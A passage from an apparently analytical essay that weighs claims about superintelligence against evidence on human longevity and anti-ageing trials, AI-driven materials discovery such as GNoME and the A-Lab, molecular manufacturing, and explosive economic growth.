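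*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that, on average, only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently in these places are expected to reach 100. Raising life expectancy to 110 would require curing or eliminating most major causes of death. *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, by one of the same researchers, adds that deaths increasingly occur between the ages of 65 and 95.

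Other demographers replied that the team had looked at the wrong populations. *Human life expectancies are still rising* tracks whichever country holds the record each year, and finds that the record is still rising in a straight line, as it has since 1840. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) examined 450 regions of Western Europe. The average yearly gain in men's life expectancy fell from 101 days in the 1990s to 65 in the 2010s. In the regions with the highest life expectancy, though, gains stayed close to two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. If human biology had imposed a limit, these regions should have reached it first.

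*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* supports Olshansky's view that gains in life expectancy are slowing. Its forecasts suggest that life expectancy will rise 37% to 52% more slowly from one birth year to the next than it did for people born between 1900 and 1938. The main reason is that few deaths among the young remain to be prevented.

De Grey made a different objection, that slow progress under ordinary medicine cannot show that a breakthrough against ageing is implausible. He is right, and Olshansky's team also wrote that its limits "are not brick walls". The dispute matters little for escape velocity, because even the record-holding countries have gained only about three months a year. Since 2000, Olshansky has had a bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who thinks the first person to reach 150 was already alive then. Both men agreed from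 the start that living to 150 would take a breakthrough against ageing.

### Slowing ageing in mice

Biologists can already slow ageing in mice. The best evidence comes from the Interventions Testing Program, funded by the US government, which tests each drug on genetically varied mice at three laboratories. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) reports that 14 drugs or combinations have lengthened life in at least one sex. Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to suppress the immune system, raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. Adding acarbose, a diabetes drug, raised the gain in males to 29%, the largest for any drug treatment in the programme. Some mutations that disrupt growth hormone lengthen life by 40% or more, but they act early in life and produce dwarf mice.

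Rapamycin worked about as well in mice that were already middle-aged, which is encouraging for human adults. Around 80% of these mice die of cancer, so a drug might lengthen their lives just by preventing tumours. But rapamycin also reduced nine of ten kinds of age-related damage in various organs, five of them by a statistically significant amount, which would be surprising if it acted only on cancer.

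The other results give reasons for caution. Nine of the 14 treatments worked only in males, and the diabetes drug canagliflozin shortened the lives of females that started it late. Fisetin, which is supposed to clear worn-out "senescent" cells, did not clear them or lengthen life. Only about 15% of the treatments that the programme's experts approve for testing work at the first dose tried.

Nobody knows how much of the benefit would carry over to people. A 25% increase would add about 20 years to a human life. De Grey argued on evolutionary grounds that drugs imitating a low-calorie diet would add a similar amount of time in every species, so people would gain only months, as mice do. Of two long studies of low-calorie diets in rhesus monkeys, one found that the diet lengthened life and the other did not.

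### Reprogramming cells

Partial reprogramming is an attempt to make old cells young again. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka showed that switching on four genes can turn an adult mouse cell into something like an embryonic stem cell. Researchers hope that switching on some of these genes more briefly will restore a cell's youthful activity without changing its type. If the genes stay on too long, cells can lose their identity and form tumours.

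*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* counts reprogramming among the methods that have extended the remaining life of old animals. The best-known figure is a 109% increase, which Macip and colleagues reported in 2024 for mice treated at about 124 weeks old. Untreated mice lived about 9 more weeks and treated ones about 18.5, so total lifespan increased by only around 7%.

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the company Life Biosciences to begin testing partial reprogramming in people. The trial involves patients with optic nerve damage and mainly tests safety. Even if it succeeds, safely treating every organ would be far harder than treating one part of the eye.

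### Trials in dogs and people

Pet dogs age faster than people, share their homes, and are treated for many of the same diseases. The TRIAD trial is giving dogs rapamycin or a placebo, and is large enough that it would probably detect a 9% change in lifespan. Two earlier trials, lasting ten weeks and six months, found no significant side effects. The company Loyal has enrolled about 1,300 older dogs in a trial of another pill, LOY-002.

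No drug is known to slow ageing in people. Most human trials have been small and have tested safety or short-term effects. In one of them, PEARL, volunteers took rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug had no clear effect on the trial's main measure, abdominal fat, although women on the higher dose gained some muscle.

For nearly a decade, researchers have been trying to start a larger trial, called TAME, to test whether the cheap diabetes drug metformin delays several diseases of old age. They have agreed with the FDA on how to measure success, but have not raised the roughly $50 million they need. Metformin is off patent, so no company would profit much from a good result. If a drug like this worked, its low price would also make it easy to distribute.

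### Why proof takes so long

A mouse study takes three to four years and costs $100,000 to $300,000. Austad and colleagues estimate that proving a drug lengthens human life would take decades and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Intelligence alone cannot remove this difficulty, because slower ageing has little effect on death rates at first.

For example, suppose a drug slows ageing by a fifth from the age of 60. By the Gompertz formula, it would add about three years of life, roughly as much as eliminating cancer. To test it, researchers would give half of a group of 60-year-old men the drug and the other half a placebo, then count deaths. The table shows how many men they would need for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

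| Length of trial | Reduction in death risk by the end | Men needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | About 270,000 |
| 10 years | 16% | About 26,000 |
| 20 years | 29% | About 1,900 |

TAME would count new illnesses as well as deaths, which would save time because illnesses are more common and come earlier. A much stronger treatment would also be quicker to prove. If it immediately halved the risk of death, a five-year trial would need only about 1,500 men. Amodei's argument that very effective drugs need smaller trials therefore applies to rejuvenation too. However, such a trial could not show how long the benefit lasts. A man who is 60 in 2031 will not turn 150 until 2121, though doctors would know much sooner if 90-year-olds were dying at the same rate as 60-year-olds.

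### Can a blood test replace the wait?

Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable marker of human ageing that stays accurate even when researchers design drugs to improve it. Companies already sell "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age, often from chemical tags on DNA. These clocks correlate with age or the risk of death, but nobody has shown that using a drug to improve the reading lengthens life. Some heart drugs corrected irregular beats while killing patients, so improving a marker doesn't prove that a drug helps.

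Austad and colleagues compare such clocks to a car's odometer, which measures how far the car has gone. Researchers testing a drug must therefore take two readings several years apart. Austad and colleagues would prefer a speedometer, a measurement that shows at once how fast a body is ageing, and have proposed 12 candidates that differ between normal mice and most kinds of slow-ageing mice. Researchers can measure these after eight months of treatment. If the measurements prove reliable, drug screening could become about four times as fast and cost a twentieth as much.

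Machine learning has given an early sign that this could work. Badenoch and colleagues trained a model on 1,051 substances in the blood of untreated male mice and male mice on four life-extending treatments. The model then correctly predicted longer life in mice on a fifth treatment it had not seen. However, it also predicted longer life for females on two drugs that don't lengthen female lives. Austad and colleagues take this as a sign that the sexes share some of the changes, but the prediction would mislead anyone choosing a drug. The evidence for the 12 candidates is also limited, because most of it comes from one laboratory and one stock of mice.

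A marker for people is harder to test. The obvious check is whether it responds to drugs that slow human ageing, but no such drugs exist yet. Proving that one works would require the long trial that the marker was meant to replace.

### What could a superintelligence do?

A superintelligence could save time by using existing medical studies, some of which have stored blood from hundreds of thousands of people and followed them for a decade or more. It could search these samples for substances that predict how quickly people later declined, then check whether life-extending drugs change the same substances in mice and dogs. It could also study patients who have taken metformin or rapamycin for years, although comparisons are unreliable because those patients were already ill when they started.

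A superintelligence could probably also choose better drugs to test. One group has proposed testing a million treatments on worms, which age about 50 times faster than mice, for less than $5 million. But it would be hard to predict which results carry over to mammals. An AI has only a handful of drugs that have worked in mice to learn from, and Austad and colleagues see no evidence that current language models choose candidates better than experts do. A superintelligence might need fewer examples if it understood the biology well enough to predict a drug's effects, but researchers would still have to test those predictions in animals that take years to age.

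De Grey's case for escape velocity offers a way around the wait. He argued that a first treatment need only add 20 or 30 years, because its users would then live to receive a better one. He suggested that the first person to reach 1,000 might be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150. People could also take promising treatments before they were proven to work, as some already do with rapamycin. But every later treatment would have to arrive in time and deal with whatever new problems appear in bodies older than any doctors have seen. Researchers would also have to develop the first treatment. In 2004 de Grey thought that, with about $100 million a year, they could probably triple the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years, but nobody has yet come close.

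Slowing human ageing is very likely possible. Drugs slow it in other mammals, and *Hacking Aging* points out that no law of nature makes the risk of death rise exponentially with age. In some species the risk rises very slowly or falls. Amodei notes that some turtles live 200 years, so a human lifespan of 150 years would break no general biological limit, though we can learn little from turtles' lifespans about how to alter an adult human. Longevity escape velocity is more doubtful, because it requires an unbroken series of successes and nobody has achieved the first.

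The dates are much less plausible than the benefits. By 2036 a superintelligence might well have found drugs that slow ageing in dogs and improve promising markers in people. Reaching escape velocity by 2032 would require death rates to start falling by about 8% a year almost immediately, using treatments that do not yet exist. Amodei's doubling could in principle happen within the 5 to 10 years he gives if someone found a powerful enough treatment, though he admits that people might not yet know it had happened.

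## Could AI produce new materials and molecular machines at will?

AI can already propose new materials far faster than anyone can make them. To become a product, a proposed compound must prove stable, someone must find a way to make it, its measured properties must be useful, and factories must be able to produce it cheaply and reliably.

The later steps can take decades. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas reported in 1997 that lithium iron phosphate could store charge in a battery. But it conducted electricity poorly, so researchers had to learn to coat its particles with carbon, and manufacturers then spent years cutting its cost. By 2024 the material was in nearly half of the world's new electric car batteries.

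A new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory into use, according to Zhang Zengzhi of the Chinese Materials Research Society. Zhan (2026), in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* ("Will AI that finds new materials replace scientists?"), quotes him as saying that the United States set out in 2011 to halve that time, and China later did the same. The goal has generally not been met anywhere in the world.

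### What "stable" means

Chemists predict stability by comparing energies. If a compound has less energy than any mixture of other known compounds containing the same atoms, it has no tendency to break up into them, and chemists say it lies on the "convex hull". It can stop being on the hull if someone finds a compound or mixture of the same atoms with even less energy.

The usual calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal, in which each position belongs to one element. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, and heat favours this disorder. When two elements share a position equally, the disorder lowers the crystal's free energy by

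k × T × ln 2

for each shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this comes to 0.076 electronvolts. If a quarter of the atoms sit in shared positions, the average is 0.019 electronvolts per atom. That may sound tiny, but many predicted compounds beat their rivals by no more than this. A furnace may then produce a disordered crystal that chemists already know, instead of the new ordered one.

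### GNoME

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that searches for stable crystals. It generates candidates partly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy, a slower quantum calculation checks the best ones, and the results train the network for the next round. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of GNoME's choices that passed the check rose from under 6% to over 80% over six rounds.

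GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were more stable than known alternatives. Of these, 381,000 still counted as stable when compared with the other new structures as well. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), compared the result to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

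Independent experimenters had already made 736 of the predicted crystals. GNoME can therefore predict real crystals, but this number doesn't show how often its predictions are right, because chemists may have tried and failed to make some of the others, and nobody knows how many.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined part of the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known type of structure. Many entries gave separate positions in the crystal to elements that would almost certainly mix, such as zirconium and hafnium. About 42,000 entries, or 11%, contained highly radioactive elements, some of which exist only in tiny amounts.

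Cheetham and Seshadri also argued that a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, so GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds and no new materials. They still thought the method was sound. They noted that most breakthroughs in the field, including lithium-ion batteries, came from exploring known compounds, so a longer list of real compounds could help.

DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all its claims, according to *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. It said that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it had deliberately looked for known structures with different elements. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the compounds are useful. Leslie Schoop, a Princeton chemist, told 404 Media that researchers know the properties of only a fraction of the roughly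 50,000 inorganic crystals they already have.

### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, takes the next step and makes the compounds. Software trained on published recipes chooses the ingredients and the temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them and take X-ray measurements, which other software uses to identify the crystals. If less than half of the sample is the intended compound, the A-Lab tries another recipe.

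In November 2023 its creators reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Schoop, Robert Palgrave of University College London and others rechecked the measurements and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that none of the compounds was new. Two thirds were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew, and the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns.

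Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab project, replied that a person could analyse the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (Chemistry World, 2024). Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later wrote in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the successes, but four were inconclusive. They also removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake.

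The A-Lab's corrected result is 36 successes from 57 targets, counting partly disordered versions. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 30% of the 353 recipes worked. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 clear failures, and people made two of those compounds by regrinding the samples and heating them further. The A-Lab clearly sped up the laboratory work, but its creators and critics took far longer than its 17-day run to establish what it had made.

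### Results by 2026

Physicists at the University of Florida ran a stricter test, described in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). They melted together the ingredients for 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. Eight formed ordered crystals of the right composition, though two of these had a different structure from the one predicted. Three of the eight were already known, and three had not been reported before.

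Di Gianluca and colleagues also reviewed earlier tests, whose results varied enormously.

| Compounds tested | Tried | Made |
|---|---|---|
| One chemical family that chemists understand well | 16 | 15, all new |
| Sulfides and selenides | 15 | None |
| A-Lab targets, after correction | 57 | 36, including partly disordered versions |
| Targets from a database | 16 | 7, of which 6 were already known |
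| Florida targets | 34 | 8, of which 3 were entirely new |

Simple checks could prevent much of the wasted effort. Eleven of the Florida targets had a low predicted risk of disorder, lay below the hull in one large database and had structures that would stay stable as their atoms vibrated. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The physicists derived these rules from the same 34 attempts, so they still need to test the rules on new compounds.

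Newer AI tools have had similar trouble. In 2025 Microsoft introduced MatterGen, which designs crystals with requested properties, and its researchers made one as a demonstration. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that the crystal was essentially a slightly less stiff version of a tantalum–chromium oxide that chemists had reported in 1971 and that was in MatterGen's reference data.

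AI has also led to compounds with useful measured properties. Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used machine learning to screen about 32 million candidates for solid battery electrolytes, which carry charge without a flammable liquid. Experts chose among the results, and chemists then made a new family of sodium–lithium–yttrium chlorides that conducted ions better, according to *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026). Nobody has yet used them in a commercial battery.

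Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on graphene, said in late 2026 that he had seen no major breakthrough from AI in materials discovery. But Jeffrey Snyder of Northwestern University says that developing an alloy can now take six months to three years, when it might once have taken 20 years. Both can be right, because alloy developers often adjust a known recipe that factories can already use.

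General-purpose AI models still struggle to work out how to make the materials they propose. In its *Material Discovery Bench*, the company Discovered Materials asked seven models to find electrical insulators that would carry heat out of computer chips. All seven found candidates by calculation, but only GPT-5.6 Sol found one with a plausible recipe. Developers have since released stronger models.

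Meanwhile, laboratories are automating more of the work. PNNL has built an AI system that turns a researcher's goal into instructions for a laboratory robot, though an expert must still oversee it (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Inside AutoLabs*). In November the University of Nottingham announced a "self-driving" materials laboratory (Attwood, 2026, *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*).

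A superintelligence could probably predict disorder and choose recipes much better than present systems. Physicists already know how to calculate disorder, but doing so for millions of candidates would take too much computing power. Durability would be harder to predict. Chemists know of more than 100,000 metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals that can trap gases. But the chemist Jürgen Caro told Zhan that the main problem is making the existing ones survive moisture and impurities. These frameworks need long tests under realistic conditions, as do the materials for fusion reactors.

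### LK-99

In July 2023, researchers in South Korea claimed to have made a material, LK-99, that carried electricity without resistance at ordinary pressure and temperatures up to 127 °C. Known superconductors, the materials that carry electricity this way, work at ordinary pressure only when they are very cold. LK-99 was a lead phosphate mineral with copper replacing some of the lead. As evidence, the researchers offered a sharp drop in resistance and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

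Within days, other laboratories were trying to make the material, because the ingredients were cheap and the recipe took only a few days. Some theorists published calculations showing that its electrons might have features often found in superconductors. Many people online took these as confirmation, although the calculations had not shown that the material superconducts.

By mid-August researchers had explained both observations. The samples contained copper sulfide, whose resistance falls sharply at about 104 °C when its crystal structure changes. Ordinary magnetism could account for the partial floating. A team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart then grew pure crystals without any copper sulfide and found that they were insulators.

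Independent laboratories settled an extraordinary claim in about a month because the original group had published a recipe that anyone with a furnace could try. But the first attempts to copy it also reproduced the impurity, so someone had to make a purer sample to settle the question. If an AI proposed thousands of superconductors, laboratories would have to do this work for each one, often with much harder recipes.

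### The disowned MIT paper

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, released a paper that seemed to measure how AI affected materials research. It described more than 1,000 scientists at an unnamed American company, who supposedly got access to an AI tool at different times. Many articles discussed the paper, including Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future*.

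According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company produced 17% more prototypes using the new materials. The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the paper. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked them how the tool worked and whether the company had really used it. They could not resolve these doubts and reported them to MIT.

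In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper's withdrawal and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. Privacy rules kept MIT from publishing its review, so outsiders don't know exactly what the review found. But without trustworthy data, the 44% figure can't be used as evidence for or against AI.

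The paper survived for six months because no outsider could repeat the study, interview the scientists or inspect the materials. Experts could judge only whether the methods and results looked plausible, and both did. AI companies' claims about productivity in their own laboratories deserve similar caution when the data are secret.

### Atomically precise manufacturing

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a far more ambitious way to make things in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992). He argued that machines the size of large molecules could build objects by guiding each chemical reaction to an exact place. This method, called atomically precise manufacturing, would let people make almost any stable structure that such reactions could produce, including computers and engines far smaller than today's.

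Drexler imagined tiny arms working in a vacuum. The tip of an arm would carry a reactive fragment, such as a pair of carbon atoms, and press it against a chosen spot on a growing piece of diamond. If the diamond held the fragment more strongly than the tip did, the fragment would stay behind when the arm withdrew.

Heat makes such an arm shake, and Drexler calculated by how much. For an arm of stiffness s, the typical error in position is

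√(k × T / s)

At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm could usually hit the right spot. An arm a hundred times less stiff would wobble by 0.2 nanometres and often miss. This is one reason Drexler proposed building the machines from very stiff materials such as diamond.

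A single arm would be too slow to make anything large. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and an arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to assemble it. Ten thousand trillion arms working at once would need about an hour and a half. The first machines would therefore have to make more machines, and those would have to work together in a factory.

### The exchange between Drexler and Smalley

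The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In 2001 he argued that controlling a reaction would mean controlling every atom around it, and that the "fingers" needed to do this would be too fat to fit into the space. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to them and not come off.

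Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a molecule by one end and let ordinary chemical forces complete the reaction. Enzymes also guide reactions without gripping every atom, as do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

In letters published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work in water. He argued that machines like them could not make steel, silicon chips or most other products of modern industry. He also wrote that pushing two molecules together without something like an enzyme would seldom produce the intended reaction. Drexler answered that his proposed factories would contain no enzymes or water, and that controlling where molecules meet would prevent most unwanted reactions.

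Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. In 1999 physicists at Cornell University used a microscope's tip to pick up single carbon monoxide molecules and bond them to iron atoms, and in 2003 researchers in Japan removed and replaced single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. But these experiments were slow and used very cold surfaces. Smalley also doubted that the right reaction would happen reliably in thousands of different positions, and resolving that doubt requires experiments.

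A US National Research Council panel reached a similar view in 2006. It found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of reactions of such a factory, and recommended experiments to find out. In 2008, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published quantum calculations for nine tools that could, in theory, build diamond and make more of the same tools. Nobody has built even a small working machine this way.

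### What biology proves

We know that molecular machines that manufacture things are physically possible because living cells contain them. A bacterial ribosome reads instructions from a gene and adds 15 to 20 amino acids a second to a protein. Another machine, ATP synthase, spins like a motor to make the cell's fuel. Under good conditions, a whole bacterium can copy itself in about 20 minutes.

But a ribosome doesn't build the way Drexler proposed. Random motion in the surrounding water brings it ready-made parts of about 20 kinds, and it joins them into a chain that then folds largely by itself. Cells can make hard things such as bone and shell, but none makes diamond gears or steel.

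A ribosome also makes roughly one mistake per several thousand amino acids. Cells tolerate this because they destroy faulty proteins and make new ones. At one error per 10,000 atoms placed, a machine part of a million atoms would contain about 100 misplaced atoms, and a rigid part might jam. Drexler's designs need far greater accuracy, and evolution has produced no dry, diamond-like machine that achieves it.

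Physics probably permits some form of atomically precise manufacturing that could make a much wider range of things than a cell can, but we don't yet have a route from present tools to the first factory. In 1981 Drexler suggested starting with designed proteins, and AI has since made these much easier to design. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made protein axles and rings that fitted together like parts of a motor, although nothing drove them to turn in one direction.

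A superintelligence could plan this route in far more detail and simulate many of the reactions. It could also find designs that tolerate errors, or that start with proteins and gradually move to stiffer materials. But each generation of tools would have to build the next, so many of the experiments would have to run one after another. Nobody knows how many generations it would take, so there is little evidence for any predicted date for Altman's nanobots.

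## Would superintelligence bring explosive growth and end poverty?

Economists who write about AI often call growth above 30% a year "explosive", a threshold that the researcher Tom Davidson used in 2021. An economy growing by 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with about 35 years at 2%, and is nearly 14 times as large after a decade. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, reviews the arguments for and against AI causing such growth. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades. Only a few small countries have grown explosively for several years running, usually after finding oil. Guyana's output grew by an average of about 40% a year from 2020 to 2024 because of oil.

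### How growth could explode

The argument for explosive growth is that AI would stop the supply of workers from limiting growth. Economists usually describe output as depending on workers and capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. If a country doubled its capital but not its workforce, its output would rise by only about a quarter, because it would have too few people to use the extra machines. Doubling both would double output. Companies can build machines much faster than populations grow, so the supply of workers holds growth back. If AI could do any job, with robots for the physical ones, companies could add workers by building more computers and robots.

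Companies could then reinvest what the machines produced. Once machines do all the work, output rises in proportion to capital, and the yearly growth rate is

share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, and each year gets 40 cents of output from each dollar of capital and loses 5% of its capital to wear. These figures are roughly right for a rich country today. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, so replacing every worker would not be enough to produce explosive growth. The economy would also have to invest more, or get more output from each dollar of capital.

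| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if 20% of output is invested | Growth if 50% is invested |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% | 15% |
| $0.80 | 11% | 35% |
| $1.60 | 27% | 75% |

A robot that cost $50,000 and did work worth $80,000 a year would match the bottom row. Research could move the economy down the table by making robots cheaper and more productive. A richer economy could also pay for more AI researchers, whose ideas every factory could use at once. The growth rate would then keep rising, unless new ideas became harder to find too quickly.

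Past economic growth is a partial precedent for explosive growth. For thousands of years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. World growth rose from a small fraction of 1% a year before 1700 to several per cent in the twentieth century. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and extra output stopped producing extra people. AI could restore the feedback, because extra output could buy more AI to produce ideas.

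Epoch AI has built these steps into a computer model, *GATE* (2025). One module covers how investment makes AI more capable, a second covers how many tasks more capable AI can take over, and a third covers how automation changes the economy. The extra output then funds more investment in AI. The results depend on the model's assumptions, but anyone can change these and run the model online to find out which ones matter.

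Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They judged it plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was not yet justified. Some forecasters are bolder. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than most economists do, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026).

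Explosive growth could not last long on one planet if energy use grew as fast as output. Thirty years of growth at 30% a year would multiply output about 2,600 times. Multiplying today's energy use by the same amount would take about 40% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, reached a far lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a standard rule that when a task gets cheaper, the whole economy gains roughly the task's share of total costs multiplied by the saving.

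Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy. Companies could profitably automate about 23% of that work within ten years, and doing so would cut its cost by around 15%. Multiplying the three figures gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices, put different numbers into the same kind of calculation, and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate.

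Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early chatbots and image-recognition software, so his result is a forecast for that kind of AI and is weak evidence about superintelligence. If AI could take over half of all work and halve its cost, the same multiplication would give 25% extra growth over a decade, or about 2.3% a year. But this method is accurate only for small changes. To estimate the effect of a very large one, economists need to know how much each task depends on the others.

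### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues that even enormous progress on some tasks may do little for the economy as a whole. His favourite example, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the computer. A desktop machine is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he notes that computers can do matrix calculations very quickly, but people must still decide which ones to do.

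Jones calls the slow tasks weak links. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Most production is less fragile, so economists measure how badly a shortage of one task hurts with the **elasticity of substitution**, which is lower when it is harder to substitute other tasks for the scarce one. At an elasticity of 0.5, if one task becomes 10% more expensive relative to another, people cut the relative amount they use by only about 5%.

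Take an economy with two equally important tasks, producing amounts A and B, and an elasticity of 0.5. Total output is

Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

When A and B are both 1, Y is 1. If AI makes the first task ten times as productive, Y is 2/(0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. As A grows without limit, 1/A approaches zero and Y approaches 2. Unlimited productivity in half of the economy therefore only doubles output, the same ceiling Amdahl's law gives when AI speeds up half of a project.

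| Elasticity | First task 10 times as productive | 100 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

The ceiling assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the two tasks began with equal numbers of workers, and everyone from the first could move to the second and do it as well as the workers already there, B would double and output would quadruple, but this would still be a one-off gain.

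At an elasticity of 0.5, the first task's share of all spending would also fall, from half at the start to about 1% once it is 100 times as productive, because its products would be so much cheaper. So Sam Altman may be right that abundance could be hard to see in national accounts.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to real industries. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise total output by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. They then suppose that AI does all the work a person could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in that work would raise total output by less than 20% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, raise it by 50% at 0.5, and more than triple it at 0.75.

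Those figures leave out the effect of AI on research, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation and new ideas speed each other up. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer describes a real economy at that point, but it shows extraordinarily fast growth before then. The figures are provisional, and Bayesian Investor, writing in July 2026, gives growth in the faster scenario as 13% by 2040.

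The slow scenario relies on estimates from ChatGPT, which the two economists asked to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. From its answers, they calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The history is therefore too uncertain to rule out faster growth, even if the weak-links idea is right.

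### Does any essential task stay with people?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. But if 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their candidates for such tasks include running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and comforting a patient with dementia at night.

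Optimists would remove rewiring from that list, because a robot with good enough hands and judgement could do it. The kindergarten is harder to judge, because most parents might still insist on a person even if a robot could look after the children perfectly well. Professional sport, another of Jones and Tonetti's examples, needs human players almost by definition, but an economy can function without it. Only tasks that are both essential and impossible to automate would prevent explosive growth, and nobody has identified one with certainty.

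People also find ways to do without scarce labour. Supermarkets gave customers shelves and trolleys in place of assistants who fetched each item, before any machine could do the assistants' work. Such redesign makes the elasticity higher over decades than over a few years. Legal barriers lower the elasticity. For example, if the law requires a human doctor to sign every prescription, AI cannot take over that task however capable it becomes.

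Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Statistics will not settle the matter soon, because in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, the economies with and without permanent human tasks grow at almost identical rates for 75 years.

Output could still grow greatly even if people always had to do 5% of tasks. By their formula, automating the other 95% without limit would multiply output about 3.6 times at an elasticity of 0.3, and 20 times at 0.5. Spread over 30 years, a 20-fold rise is growth of more than 10% a year. That falls short of an explosion but is faster than any large economy has grown for that long.

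### Adoption, profits and productivity so far

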